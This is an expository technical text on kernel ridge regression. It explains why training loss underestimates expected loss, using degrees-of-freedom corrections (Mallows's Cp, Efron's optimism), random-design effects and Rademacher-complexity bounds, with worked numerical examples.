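# Training Loss as a Guide to Expected Loss in Penalised Kernel Models

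## Kernel models with a penalty, training loss and expected loss

A kernel model predicts a number from an input by comparing that input with examples whose answers are known. It makes the comparison with a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that is large when two inputs are alike and small when they are not. Statisticians use kernel models to fit curves without fixing their shape in advance. Theorists also study them because the best fit has an exact formula and because very wide neural networks trained by gradient descent behave like kernel models with one particular kernel.

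A kernel model can fit almost any data, including noise, so people fit it with a penalty on the roughness of the curve. Fitting the model also gives its average loss on the training sample, but people want to know its average loss on new examples. The two differ partly because the training loss is computed on the same data used to choose the curve.

### A Gaussian kernel on the line

Let the inputs be real numbers and take k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/(2h²)). The bandwidth h sets the distance over which two inputs count as similar. With h = 1, inputs one unit apart have kernel value 0.61, and inputs three units apart have 0.011. For a fixed point z, k(x, z) is a bump centred on z.

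Weighted sums of such bumps, f = Σ c_i k(·, z_i), with positive or negative weights c_i, can form curves of many shapes. These sums and their limits make up the kernel's function space, called the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The squared norm of such a sum is ‖f‖² = Σ_i Σ_j c_i c_j k(z_i, z_j).

The norm of f increases with both its height and its roughness. Kanagawa and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, write ‖f‖² as an integral over frequencies. For the Gaussian kernel, the weight on the component of f at frequency ω is proportional to exp(h²ω²/2). At h = 1 this factor is about 1.6 for ω = 1 and 3,000 for ω = 4, so a fast wiggle adds far more to ‖f‖² than a slow one of the same height. For the Matérn family, which includes the sharp-peaked Laplace kernel exp(−|x − x′|/h), the weight grows only as a power of the frequency, so fast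 wiggles are penalised less.

The norm of f also bounds its value at every point. Since f(x) is the inner product of f with the bump at x, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives |f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖√k(x,x), as Wu (2025) shows in *Theoretical Analysis of KRR*. If b² is the largest value of k(x,x), then |f(x)| ≤ b‖f‖ for every x. The Gaussian kernel has b = 1, so |f(x)| never exceeds ‖f‖.

### The penalised objective and its solution

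Kernel ridge regression picks the function f̂ that minimises the penalised objective

(1/n) Σ (y_i − f(x_i))² + λ‖f‖²

over the whole function space, given n examples (x_i, y_i) and a penalty λ > 0. The space usually has infinitely many dimensions, yet the answer always has the form f̂(x) = Σ α_i k(x, x_i), with one bump per training input. To see why, split any candidate f into a part built from those n bumps and a remainder orthogonal to all of them. The remainder is zero at every training input, because f(x_i) is the inner product of f with the bump at x_i. It leaves the training loss alone and adds to the norm, so dropping it can only help. This is the representer theorem.

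The remaining problem is to find n numbers, the entries of α. Let K be the n×n matrix of values k(x_i, x_j) and y the vector of outputs. The objective becomes (1/n)‖y − Kα‖² + λαᵀKα. Setting its derivative to zero gives K(K + nλI)α = Ky, which α = (K + nλI)⁻¹y solves.

The fitted values at the training inputs are therefore Sy, where S = K(K + nλI)⁻¹. The trace of S is the degrees of freedom of the fit. The residuals are y − Sy = nλα, so each training error is nλ times the coefficient of the kernel function centred at that example, and the training loss is nλ²‖α‖².

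The factor n in front of λ causes a good deal of confusion, because other authors leave it out. Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024), in *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, sum the squared errors instead of averaging them, and still call the penalty λ. Liu, in *Learning with kernel*, puts a half in front of both the sum and the penalty. Writing c for the penalty in these two versions, the conversions are:

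| Objective | Matrix in the solution | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| (1/n) Σ (y_i − f(x_i))² + λ‖f‖² | K + nλI | none |
| Σ (y_i − f(x_i))² + c‖f‖² | K + cI | λ = c/n |
| ½ Σ (y_i − f(x_i))² + (c/2)‖f‖² | K + cI | λ = c/n |

The amount added to the diagonal of K equals nλ, whatever notation a paper uses. In Gaussian process regression, a Bayesian method with the same predictions, this amount is the noise variance σ², so λ = σ²/n. The difference between conventions matters most when n varies. With a summed-loss penalty of c = 1, λ is 0.01 at 100 examples and 0.0001 at 10,000, so holding c constant makes λ shrink toward zero as n grows.

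### Five numbers from one fit

Suppose inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and h is such that k(0, 1) = ½. The target function g has g(0) = 1 and g(1) = 0, and each output is the target plus noise of +1 or −1, decided by a fair coin flip. The coin flip is unpredictable, so no predictor has an expected loss below 1.

Suppose we draw two examples, (0, 2) and (1, 1), where the noise is +1 both times. With λ = ¼, nλ is ½ and the formula gives α = (1.25, 0.25), so f̂(0) = 1.375 and f̂(1) = 0.875.

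| Quantity | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss (empirical risk) | average loss of f̂ on the n training examples | 0.203 |
| Penalised objective | training loss plus λ‖f̂‖² | 0.688 |
| Expected loss (risk) | average loss of f̂ on a new example | 1.453 |
| Generalisation gap | expected loss minus training loss | 1.250 |
| Excess risk | expected loss minus the lowest any predictor can reach | 0.453 |

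The training loss here is below 1, the lowest expected loss any predictor can have, so it is not just a noisy estimate of the expected loss. Adding the penalty brings it closer to the expected loss, but the penalty is there to choose the function, and the resulting objective is no better justified as an estimate. The objective is 0.688, still less than half the expected loss of 1.453.

A small gap between training and expected loss also does not guarantee a small excess risk. As λ grows without limit, f̂ shrinks to the zero function, whatever the data. The training loss of the zero function is an unbiased estimate of its expected loss, since the data no longer influence which function is chosen. But its expected loss is 1.5 and its excess risk is 0.5, slightly worse than the excess risk of the fit above.

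Papers measure excess risk against different benchmarks. *Deep learning* (Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, 2021) subtracts the lowest expected loss over all functions, as in the table. *Algorithmic Stability I* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) subtracts the lowest expected loss within the set that the algorithm searches. The two measures differ by the approximation error, which is how much higher the lowest expected loss is within that set than over all functions. A bound on the second measure does not bound this error.

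### Which directions the fit picks up first

In the example, the two-point kernel matrix has eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5. The fit keeps 1.5/(1.5 + ½) = 75% of the part of y common to both points and 0.5/(0.5 + ½) = 50% of the difference between them. Every penalised kernel model shrinks its data along each eigenvector in this way.

The general version needs the distribution ρ of the inputs. Consider the operator that sends a function f to ∫ k(·, x) f(x) dρ(x), a smoothed copy of f. Its eigenfunctions φ_1, φ_2, … are the functions that this smoothing only rescales, by factors μ_1 ≥ μ_2 ≥ … > 0. (Most papers write λ_j for these eigenvalues, which invites a clash with the penalty.) The eigenfunctions are orthonormal under ρ, and Mercer's theorem rebuilds the kernel from them:

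k(x, x′) = Σ μ_j φ_j(x) φ_j(x′).

A function f = Σ a_j φ_j then has ‖f‖² = Σ a_j²/μ_j. The kernel does not depend on the input distribution ρ, but its eigenfunctions φ_j and eigenvalues μ_j do.

Kanagawa and colleagues work through the example of periodic Sobolev kernels on [0, 1] with uniform inputs. The eigenfunctions are sine and cosine waves, and for the first-order kernel a wave with m cycles has eigenvalue 1/m². A ten-cycle wave therefore adds a hundred times as much to ‖f‖² as a one-cycle wave of the same amplitude.

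With unlimited data, kernel ridge regression would minimise Σ (a_j − v_j)² + λ Σ a_j²/μ_j, where v_j is the target's coefficient on φ_j. Each coefficient can be solved for separately, which gives a_j = v_j μ_j/(μ_j + λ). At λ = 0.01 the Sobolev fit recovers 99% of a one-cycle wave, 50% of a ten-cycle wave and 1% of a hundred-cycle wave. The fit recovers large-eigenvalue directions almost completely because matching them lowers the loss a lot per unit of norm, and it recovers little of small-eigenvalue directions because the reduction in loss is small relative to the penalty.

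With n examples, the same pattern holds, but a larger number, the effective ridge ϑ, replaces λ. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021) derive this in *The Eigenlearning Framework* and call the fraction μ_j/(μ_j + ϑ) the learnability of direction j. As n grows, ϑ falls, and each direction becomes learnable roughly when ϑ falls below its eigenvalue, so directions with large eigenvalues come first. *The Eigenlearning Framework* also proves that the learnabilities over any complete basis sum to at most n. This bound is exact, but the formula for the individual fractions assumes that the eigenfunctions behave like independent Gaussian variables, which the paper's experiments support. Misiakiewicz and Saeed later proved the matching formula for the test error under conditions on the kernel's eigenvalues and eigenfunctions that several standard kernels meet.

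"First" can also refer to training time. *Spectral methods* (2026), a review, explains that when gradient descent trains a wide network, the error along each eigenfunction of the corresponding kernel shrinks at a rate set by its eigenvalue.

### A predictor fixed in advance, and one chosen from the data

If we choose a function f before seeing any data, the losses (y_i − f(x_i))² are independent draws from one distribution, whose mean is the expected loss R(f). The training loss R_n(f) is the average of these n losses, so its mean is also R(f). Its standard deviation is √(v/n), where v is the variance of a single loss, so quadrupling the data halves the standard deviation.

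If the losses also lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality turns this into a guarantee. In the form that Seldin gives in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), the bound is

R(f) ≤ R_n(f) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ.

At 95% confidence, the margin is 0.039 for 1,000 examples and 0.0039 for 100,000. For losses between 0 and M, the margin is M times as large. Squared error under Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so the argument instead needs a condition on the tails of the noise, such as sub-Gaussian tails.

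The zero function in the two-point example is a simple case of a fixed function. With one example at each input, its training loss is 2.5 or 0.5, depending on the coin at x = 0. Each value is off by 1 from its expected loss of 1.5, but the two average to exactly 1.5. The fitted function's training loss is always too low. Over the four possible noise patterns it ranges from 0.08 to 0.58, below 1, the lowest expected loss any function can have.

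The fitted function depends on the whole sample, so its n training losses are no longer independent. Worse, fitting has pulled f̂(x_i) towards y_i, so the loss on a training example no longer has the same mean as the loss on a new one. More data may not fix this. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) gives an extreme example in which inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and the label is −1 below one half and +1 above. A rule that stores the training labels and predicts +1 everywhere else makes no training errors but gets half of all new inputs wrong, at every sample size.

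### Two meanings of "uniform"

For any fixed function, a random sample rarely gives a misleading training loss. But the misleading samples differ from function to function, and minimising the training loss tends to select a function whose training loss is lower than its expected loss. The classical solution is to bound the uniform deviation, which is the largest value of |R(f) − R_n(f)| over all f in a class F. The bound then applies to every function in F, including the one chosen using the data.

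For m functions with losses between 0 and 1 and n training examples, the probability that training loss and expected loss differ by ε or more for at least one function is at most 2m·exp(−2nε²). With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, that gives a margin of 0.043 for a single function and 0.094 for a million. A kernel's function space contains infinitely many functions, so the bound has to use a limit on their norm instead of m.

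"Uniform" has this meaning throughout, unless "over inputs" follows it. A bound that is uniform over inputs holds for one fitted function at every input x. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk et al., 2026) constructs a band η(x) such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, |g(x) − f̂(x)| ≤ η(x) at all x simultaneously. Engineers want this for control systems, where a large error at a single input can cause damage. One part of the band accounts for regions with little data and the other for noise. The band requires a known upper bound on ‖g‖, the norm of the true function, which the data alone do not supply.

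Averaging η(x)² over the inputs gives an upper bound on the excess risk without using the training loss. A bound over a class relates the training loss to an average over inputs, but that average can be small even when f̂ is badly wrong at a rare input.

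## Why a fitted model's training loss is too low

In the two-point example, no pattern of noise brought the training loss up to 1, the lowest expected loss any predictor can reach. For kernel ridge regression, the training loss is on average exactly 2σ²·df(λ)/n lower than the loss on new labels at the same inputs, where σ² is the noise variance and df(λ) is the trace of S. The proof takes a few lines of algebra and works for any kernel.

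### Fresh labels at the same inputs

We treat the n inputs as fixed. Each label is y_i = g(x_i) + ε_i, where g is the target function and the ε_i are uncorrelated noise terms with mean zero and variance σ². In vector form, y = g + ε, where g is now the vector of target values at the inputs. The fitted values are Sy, where S = K(K + nλI)⁻¹ depends on the inputs and λ but not on the labels.

The training residuals are

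y − Sy = (I − S)g + (I − S)ε.

Square them and average over the noise. The products of g with ε average to zero, and εᵀAε averages to σ² tr A for any matrix A. So

expected training loss = ‖(I − S)g‖²/n + σ²(1 − 2 tr S/n + tr S²/n).

Now draw a fresh label at each input, y′ = g + ε′, and keep the old fit. The errors are (I − S)g + ε′ − Sε. The new noise has nothing to do with the old noise, so their variances add:

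expected loss on fresh labels = ‖(I − S)g‖²/n + σ²(1 + tr S²/n).

The term ‖(I − S)g‖²/n is the squared bias, the loss from shrinking the target itself. It appears in both lines and cancels, as does the tr S² term, leaving 2σ² tr S/n = 2σ²·df(λ)/n.

The remaining term comes from the product of ε with Sε. When y_i rises by one, the fitted value at x_i rises by S_ii, the ith diagonal entry of S. The fitted value therefore contains S_ii·ε_i, which cancels part of the noise in the training label but not in a fresh label. In the two-point example, S has eigenvalues 0.75 and 0.5, so df(λ) = 1.25. With σ² = 1 and n = 2, the average gap is 1.25.

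### Counting degrees of freedom

Let μ_1 ≥ … ≥ μ_n now stand for the eigenvalues of K/n, the sample versions of the kernel operator's eigenvalues. As in the two-point example, the fit keeps a fraction μ_j/(μ_j + λ) of the labels along the jth eigenvector, and df(λ) is the sum of these fractions:

df(λ) = Σ μ_j/(μ_j + λ).

An eigenvalue far above λ adds almost 1 to the sum, an eigenvalue equal to λ adds ½, and one far below λ adds almost nothing. Ordinary least squares on p linearly independent features has p terms equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, so it has p degrees of freedom, one per parameter. A kernel model has n coefficients whatever the penalty, so the number of coefficients doesn't measure how freely it fits.

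Raising λ lowers every term in the sum. For large λ the sum is close to tr K/(nλ), which is at most b²/λ, so both df(λ) and the gap go to zero as the fit shrinks to the zero function. For some other methods, more regularisation can increase the degrees of freedom, and *When Does More Regularization Imply Fewer Degrees of Freedom?* (2013) gives examples.

As λ goes to zero, df(λ) rises to the rank of K, which is n for a Gaussian kernel with distinct inputs. The fit then passes through every label, so its training loss is zero. Its expected loss on fresh labels at the training inputs is 2σ², half from the noise in the fresh labels and half from the noise in the training labels, which the fit reproduces. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, points out that every model that fits its training data exactly has this same expected loss, however many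 parameters it has.

The sum also has a population version, the effective dimension N(λ), which appears in the theory of learning rates.

### One hundred points of pure noise

Suppose n = 100, μ_j = 1/j², λ = 0.01 and the target is zero everywhere, so the labels are pure noise. The jth term of df(λ) is 1/(1 + j²/100), which is also the fraction of a j-cycle wave that the Sobolev fit keeps at this penalty. The first ten terms add up to 7.6 and the other ninety to 6.6, so df(λ) ≈ 14.2. The squared terms add up to tr S² ≈ 7.35.

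The expected training loss is then σ²(1 − 0.284 + 0.074) ≈ 0.789σ². The expected loss on fresh labels is σ²(1 + 0.074) ≈ 1.074σ², so the gap is 0.284σ². Someone who trusted the training loss would conclude that the model explains about a fifth of the variance in the labels, even though the labels are pure noise.

The fit has raised the loss on fresh labels to 0.074σ² above σ² and lowered the training loss to 0.211σ² below it. In unpenalised least squares, tr S² equals tr S, so these two distances are equal. A penalty makes tr S² smaller than tr S, so a larger share of the gap between the losses comes from a training loss that is too low, and a smaller share from worse predictions.

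The same 100 eigenvalues give these results at other penalties:

| λ | df(λ) | Expected training loss | Expected loss on fresh labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 0.982σ² | 1.003σ² | 0.021σ² |
| 0.1 | 4.37 | 0.932σ² | 1.020σ² | 0.087σ² |
| 0.01 | 14.2 | 0.789σ² | 1.074σ² | 0.284σ² |
| 0.001 | 39.5 | 0.450σ² | 1.240σ² | 0.791σ² |
| 0.0001 | 78.3 | 0.073σ² | 1.639σ² | 1.566σ² |

Between λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, each tenfold cut in the penalty roughly triples the degrees of freedom, df(λ). As λ falls below 0.001, df(λ) approaches its maximum of 100.

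Bias adds the same amount to the training loss and to the loss on fresh labels, so it cancels in the gap between them. If the target lies along the tenth eigenvector and has mean square σ² over the inputs, the fit at λ = 0.01 keeps half of it, which leaves a squared bias of 0.25σ². The expected training loss rises to 1.039σ² and the expected loss on fresh labels to 1.324σ². The training loss is now above the noise variance, but the gap is still 0.284σ².

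### Mallows's Cp and Efron's covariance formula

The correction is older than kernel ridge regression. Colin Mallows, a statistician at Bell Laboratories, worked it out for choosing which variables to include in a linear regression. Mallows (1973), in *Some Comments on Cp*, dates the idea to conversations with Cuthbert Daniel around Christmas 1963, and the C is in Daniel's honour. For a least-squares fit with p coefficients, the statistic is

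Cp = RSS/σ̂² − n + 2p,

where RSS is the sum of squared residuals and σ̂² is an estimate of the noise variance. Multiplying by σ̂²/n and adding σ̂² gives RSS/n + 2σ̂²p/n, which is the training loss plus the correction derived above.

Mallows's paper also extends the statistic to ridge regression, replacing p with the same sum of eigenvalue ratios. Hoerl and Kennard, who invented ridge regression, had recommended a penalty between 0.2 and 0.3 for one data set with ten variables. The extended statistic gave a value nearer 0.02.

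Bradley Efron found the general rule behind these cases. Take any method of fitting, linear or not, and let ŷ_i be its fitted value at x_i. The old label y_i and the fresh label y′_i have the same mean and variance, but only the old one influenced ŷ_i. Expanding the two squares leaves

E(y′_i − ŷ_i)² − E(y_i − ŷ_i)² = 2 Cov(y_i, ŷ_i).

The average gap is therefore (2/n) Σ Cov(y_i, ŷ_i). For kernel ridge regression the covariance is σ²S_ii, so the gap is again 2σ²·df(λ)/n. In *How Biased is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?* (1986), Efron calls the gap the optimism of the training error and derives versions of the rule for yes-or-no outcomes and other kinds of data. In one example, a model with two parameters predicts from distance alone whether a professional football player's field-goal kicks succeed. It gets 31 of 100 kicks wrong, and Efron estimates that this error rate is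 too low by 0.012. Fitted to a random 20 of the kicks, it gets 8 wrong, and the estimated optimism is 0.066.

*Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) recounts that in 2004 Efron used the formula to define the degrees of freedom of any fitting method as the sum of these covariances divided by σ². This number can differ a good deal from the number of parameters. Best subset selection searches through all possible sets of variables, while the lasso selects them by penalising the size of the coefficients. *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (2014) reports that when both use the same number of variables on average, the training error of best subset selection is generally far more optimistic, because the search itself uses up degrees of freedom.

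### New inputs as well as new labels

Mallows treated the inputs as fixed by design, and the formula so far does the same. The expected loss in this reference is the loss on a new example, whose input is new too. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, split the extra loss at new inputs into two parts. If the inputs are independent draws from one distribution, and the noise has the same variance at every input, then

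average gap = 2σ²·E[df(λ)]/n + B⁺ + V⁺.

The excess bias B⁺ is the squared bias at a new input minus the squared bias at a training input, and the excess variance V⁺ is the same difference for the variance of the prediction.

For kernel ridge regression, B⁺ is never negative. Rosset and Tibshirani prove this by imagining a second sample with its own fit. Their argument is easiest to follow when applied to the whole gap between expected and training loss. Let f̂ be the fit to the first sample and f̂′ the fit to the second. Since f̂′ minimises the penalised objective on the second sample, its objective there is no higher than that of f̂. On average, f̂′ has the same objective on the second sample as f̂ has on the first. So the average of the training loss of f̂ plus λ‖f̂‖² is no higher than the average of its loss on the second sample plus λ‖f̂‖². The penalty is the same on both sides, so the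 average training loss cannot exceed the average expected loss.

This argument assumes that λ is fixed in advance and the examples are independent, but nothing about the target or the noise. Luo and Zhu (2025), in *Asymptotic Optimism of Random-Design Linear and Kernel Regression Models*, prove the corresponding result for fits without a penalty and then remark that a penalty can make the gap negative. By the argument above, this can happen in a single sample but not on average.

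The excess variance V⁺ can have either sign. In least squares with p features, it is at least zero, and with Gaussian inputs it equals σ²p(p + 1)/(n(n − p − 1)). With 100 examples and 10 features, this adds 0.012σ² to a fixed-input gap of 0.2σ². With 50 features, it adds 0.52σ² to a gap of 1.0σ², so ignoring the effect of new inputs would leave out about a third of the total gap even if the linear model were correct.

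V⁺ is negative under a heavy penalty. With such a penalty, the prediction at a point x gives the label y_i a weight close to k(x, x_i)/(nλ). At a training input, one of these weights uses the input's kernel value with itself, which is usually the largest. The prediction at a new input has no such weight, so it picks up less noise. Rosset and Tibshirani simulated ridge regression with 300 examples, 100 features and no signal. The variance was lower at new inputs than at the training inputs once λ passed about 0.8 in this reference's convention (250 in theirs, which sums the squared errors).

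The two-point example has both effects. If the two inputs are drawn independently, they coincide half the time, and training data containing only the input 1 give no information about the target at 0. Averaged over inputs and noise, the training loss is 0.387, the loss on fresh labels at the same inputs is 1.412 and the loss on new examples is 1.492. The last two differ by 0.08, the sum of an excess bias of 0.14 and an excess variance of −0.06.

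Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, give exact expressions for both extra terms for any method whose predictions are linear in the labels. The excess bias depends on the unknown target at inputs where there are no data, so it can't be computed from S and σ² alone. In Rosset and Tibshirani's simulations with 100 examples, 50 features and a nonlinear target, the excess bias was larger than the ordinary bias. Curth shows how much the two kinds of loss can differ for nearest-neighbour averages, which predict the mean label of the k closest training points. With no noise in the labels, k = 1 is always best at the training inputs, since each point's nearest neighbour is itself, but an intermediate k was best at new inputs.

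For smooth targets in few dimensions, the extra terms are usually minor. Rosset and Tibshirani note that when a fit converges to the target, the gap between the loss at new inputs and the loss at old inputs is generally at most of the order of the excess risk, while both losses stay above σ². The fixed-input formula is therefore a good first approximation when df(λ) is a small share of n, but a poor one when the model nearly interpolates.

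### Estimating the noise, and the sample in hand

The correction is proportional to σ², which is rarely known but can be estimated from the residuals. If the labels are pure noise, dividing the sum of squared residuals by n − 2 tr S + tr S² gives σ² on average, but bias in the fit raises the estimate. With the target along the tenth eigenvector, the estimate averages 1.32σ², and the corrected training loss is about 1.41σ², while the loss on fresh labels is 1.32σ². Efron finds that the corrected loss is also too high in least squares when σ² is estimated from a model too small to contain the truth.

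Estimating σ² also makes the corrected loss more variable. For least squares with half as many features as examples, Rosset and Tibshirani calculate that its variance is about 16 times larger with an estimate than with the true σ². For large samples, their version with the estimate is the same as generalised cross-validation, which needs no separate value of σ².

Even with σ² known, the formula gives the average gap over repeated draws of the noise. In the two-point example, with one input at 0 and one at 1, all four noise patterns can be listed:

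| Noise at 0 and 1 | Training loss | Training loss + 1.25 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 0.203 | 1.453 | 1.453 |
| +1, −1 | 0.578 | 1.828 | 1.078 |
| −1, +1 | 0.078 | 1.328 | 1.578 |
| −1, −1 | 0.078 | 1.328 | 1.828 |
| Average | 0.234 | 1.484 | 1.484 |

The corrected loss equals the expected loss on average, and in the first row it matches by chance. But it is highest for the pattern that produces the best fit and lowest for the two that produce the worst.

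Efron found the same problem in a simulation of 100 trials, each fitting a model for yes-or-no outcomes to 20 points. The estimated optimism was accurate on average, but its correlation with the actual optimism across trials was −0.84. Adding it to the training error still helped, because it removed the bias and cut the relative spread of the error estimate from 0.37 to 0.30. In the 100-point example with Gaussian noise, the gap for a single sample has mean 0.284σ² and standard deviation 0.12σ², so it could easily be 0.16σ² or 0.40σ².

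The formula also requires that λ not depend on the labels. Each penalty's corrected loss is unbiased, but the lowest of many is too low on average, because the minimum favours penalties whose estimates happened to fall below their means. *Excess Optimism* (2016) studies this bias for models tuned with estimates of this kind. Mallows had already warned against choosing the subset of variables with the smallest Cp. With many uncorrelated variables, each with a true coefficient of 1.88 standard errors, that rule gives an expected prediction error (excluding unavoidable noise) 65% higher than keeping every variable. Mallows found that choosing a ridge penalty by minimising Cp is much safer. With at least four uncorrelated variables, it beats unpenalised least squares whatever the true coefficients are.

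## Uniform bounds over a ball of functions

The correction 2σ²·df(λ)/n is an average over samples, and using it requires a value for the noise variance. A uniform bound holds for nearly every sample and requires no knowledge of the target. For a penalised kernel model, the natural class to bound is the ball of all functions with norm at most some radius B.

### The penalty sets the radius

The zero function has norm zero, so its penalised objective is just the average squared label. The fit f̂ minimises the objective and therefore can't do worse:

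λ‖f̂‖² ≤ R_n(f̂) + λ‖f̂‖² ≤ (1/n) Σ y_i².

So ‖f̂‖ is at most √(average y²/λ). In the 100-point example of pure noise, the average squared label is close to σ² and λ is 0.01, which gives a radius of about 10σ.

This argument works for any loss that is never negative. For squared loss, the exact solution gives a radius half as large, because λ‖f̂‖² = yᵀS(I − S)y/n and the eigenvalues s of S lie between 0 and 1, so s(1 − s) is at most ¼. The same formula gives the average squared norm of a fit to pure noise, σ²(tr S − tr S²)/(nλ). In the example this is about 6.9σ², so the typical fitted norm is about 2.6σ.

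Wu compares f̂ with the target instead of the zero function. Suppose the target is in the kernel's function space with norm at least 1, k(x,x) never exceeds 1, and the noise never exceeds σ ≤ 1 in size. Then, with high probability, a penalty of at least 3(1 + √(2 ln(2/δ)))σ/√n keeps ‖f̂‖ below twice the norm of the target. At δ = 0.05, this minimum penalty is about 11σ/√n. The radius stays fixed as n grows and λ shrinks, while √(average y²/λ) keeps growing. However, the radius depends on the norm of the target, which is unknown.

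### From a second sample to random signs

The next step is to bound the average, over samples, of the largest value of R(f) − R_n(f) in the ball. The standard method, called symmetrisation, starts by imagining a second sample of n examples. R(f) is the average loss of f on such a sample. The largest value of an average is at most the average of the largest values, so the quantity we want is no bigger than the average of

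largest over f of (1/n) Σ (ℓ′_i(f) − ℓ_i(f)),

where ℓ_i(f) is the loss of f on the ith real example and ℓ′_i(f) is its loss on the ith imagined one.

The two ith examples come from the same distribution, so exchanging them changes no probabilities. It only flips the sign of the ith term. We can therefore multiply every term by its own fair coin flip s_i = ±1 without changing the average. Taking the largest value separately for the real and the imagined sample then gives at most twice

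average over s of the largest over f of (1/n) Σ s_i ℓ_i(f).

This last expression is the Rademacher complexity of the losses, which measures how well they can match random signs. A single function has complexity 0, because the signs cancel on average. A class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the sample has complexity 1.

Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, developed many of the rules for calculating with this quantity. Their definition includes a factor of 2 and takes the absolute value of the sum, so their formulas differ from the ones here by small constants.

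### The complexity of a ball

For the functions themselves, the calculation is short. The sum Σ s_i f(x_i) is the inner product of f with Σ s_i k(·, x_i). Over a ball of radius B, this inner product is largest when f points in the same direction, and its value is then B times the norm of Σ s_i k(·, x_i). The squared norm is Σ_i Σ_j s_i s_j k(x_i, x_j). Terms with i ≠ j average to zero, which leaves Σ k(x_i, x_i) = tr K. Since the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average,

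Rademacher complexity of the ball ≤ B√(tr K)/n ≤ Bb/√n.

The dimension of the function space does not appear in the bound, so the bound holds even when the dimension is infinite. The only inequality in the first step is the one about square roots, which loosens the bound by at most a factor of √2.

The bound depends on the complexity of the losses, though, which the contraction step relates to the complexity of the functions. If changing a prediction by an amount t never changes the loss by more than Lt, the loss is Lipschitz with constant L, and the losses have at most L times the complexity of the functions.

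The proof handles one example at a time. Averaging over the sign of the first example gives half the largest value, over pairs f and f′, of ℓ_1(f) − ℓ_1(f′) plus terms from the other examples. The Lipschitz condition bounds the difference by L|f(x_1) − f′(x_1)|. Swapping f and f′ doesn't change the other terms, so the absolute value can be dropped. The resulting bound equals the original average with Lf(x_1) in place of ℓ_1(f). Repeating these steps for each example gives the result. Bartlett and Mendelson credit the inequality to Ledoux and Talagrand.

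Squared loss has no single Lipschitz constant because its slope grows with the error. One remedy is to cap the loss at 9σ², which limits the slope to 6σ. For the zero function under Gaussian noise, the cap lowers the expected loss by only about 0.5%.

### From the average sample to nearly every sample

The argument so far bounds the largest deviation only on average over samples. If the loss lies between 0 and M, replacing one training example changes R_n(f) by at most M/n for every f, so it changes the largest deviation by at most M/n. Suppose a function of n independent variables changes by at most c_i when only the ith variable changes. By McDiarmid's inequality, the function exceeds its mean by t or more with probability at most exp(−2t²/Σc_i²). With c_i = M/n, the largest deviation exceeds its mean by more than M√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at most δ.

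The same argument works for R_n(f) − R(f). Allowing a failure probability of δ/2 in each direction gives the final inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f with ‖f‖ ≤ B satisfies

|R(f) − R_n(f)| ≤ 2LBb/√n + M√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The second term is the margin that the two-sided Hoeffding inequality gives for one function fixed in advance. The first term is all the extra margin needed for the bound to hold for every function in the infinite ball at once.

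Bartlett and Mendelson give a version for classifiers. It bounds the probability of a wrong label by a training cost, which counts any example classified with a margin below γ, plus

4B√(tr K)/(γn) + (8/γ + 1)√(ln(4/δ)/(2n)).

For a kernel with k(x,x) = 1, a radius of 10, a margin of 1 and 10,000 examples, the added terms come to 0.53 at 95% confidence, which is more than the 0.5 error rate of a coin flip.

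### Using the norm actually found

The inequality requires a radius chosen before seeing the data, but the fitted norm is usually well below any radius known in advance. A union over radii solves this. Fix a list of radii r, 2r, 3r and so on, and apply the inequality to the jth radius with failure probability 6δ/(π²j²). These probabilities add up to δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ all the inequalities hold together. Then use the smallest radius on the list that is at least ‖f̂‖:

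|R(f̂) − R_n(f̂)| ≤ 2Lb(‖f̂‖ + r)/√n + M√(ln(π²j²/(3δ))/(2n)).

If r = 0.1σ and the fitted norm is 2.6σ, j is about 27. At 95% confidence, with 100 examples and M = 9σ², the last term rises from 1.2σ² to 2.1σ². Bartlett and Mendelson use the same method in their bound for decision trees, with a list of Lipschitz constants.

Another solution is to fix a radius r and minimise the training loss subject to ‖f‖ ≤ r, so that the fitted function lies in a known ball. Page and Grünewälder (2017) study this estimator in *Ivanov-Regularised Least-Squares Estimators over Large RKHSs and Their Interpolation Spaces*. The estimator is a kernel ridge fit whose penalty depends on the data, and bisection finds that penalty in a few fits.

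### The 100-point example

The eigenvalues 1/j² of K/n sum to 1.635, so tr K is 163.5 and √(tr K)/n is 0.128. Suppose k(x,x) is the same at every input, as with a Gaussian kernel, so that b/√n is also 0.128. With L = 6σ, the first term of the bound is 2 × 6σ × 0.128 × B, or 1.53σB.

With a radius of 10σ, the radius-dependent term of the bound is 15σ², which exceeds the 9σ² cap on the loss, so the bound is uninformative. Using the typical fitted norm of 2.6σ as the radius reduces this term to about 4σ². Adding the training loss of 0.79σ² and the confidence term of 2.1σ² gives an upper limit of about 7σ² on the expected loss, whereas always predicting zero has an expected loss of σ². The actual average gap between expected and training loss is 0.284σ².

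Without the cap, the result is far worse. If labels lie within 3σ of zero, a function in the ball of radius 10σ can differ from a label by almost 16σ. The Lipschitz constant is then about 32σ, and the first term is about 81σ².

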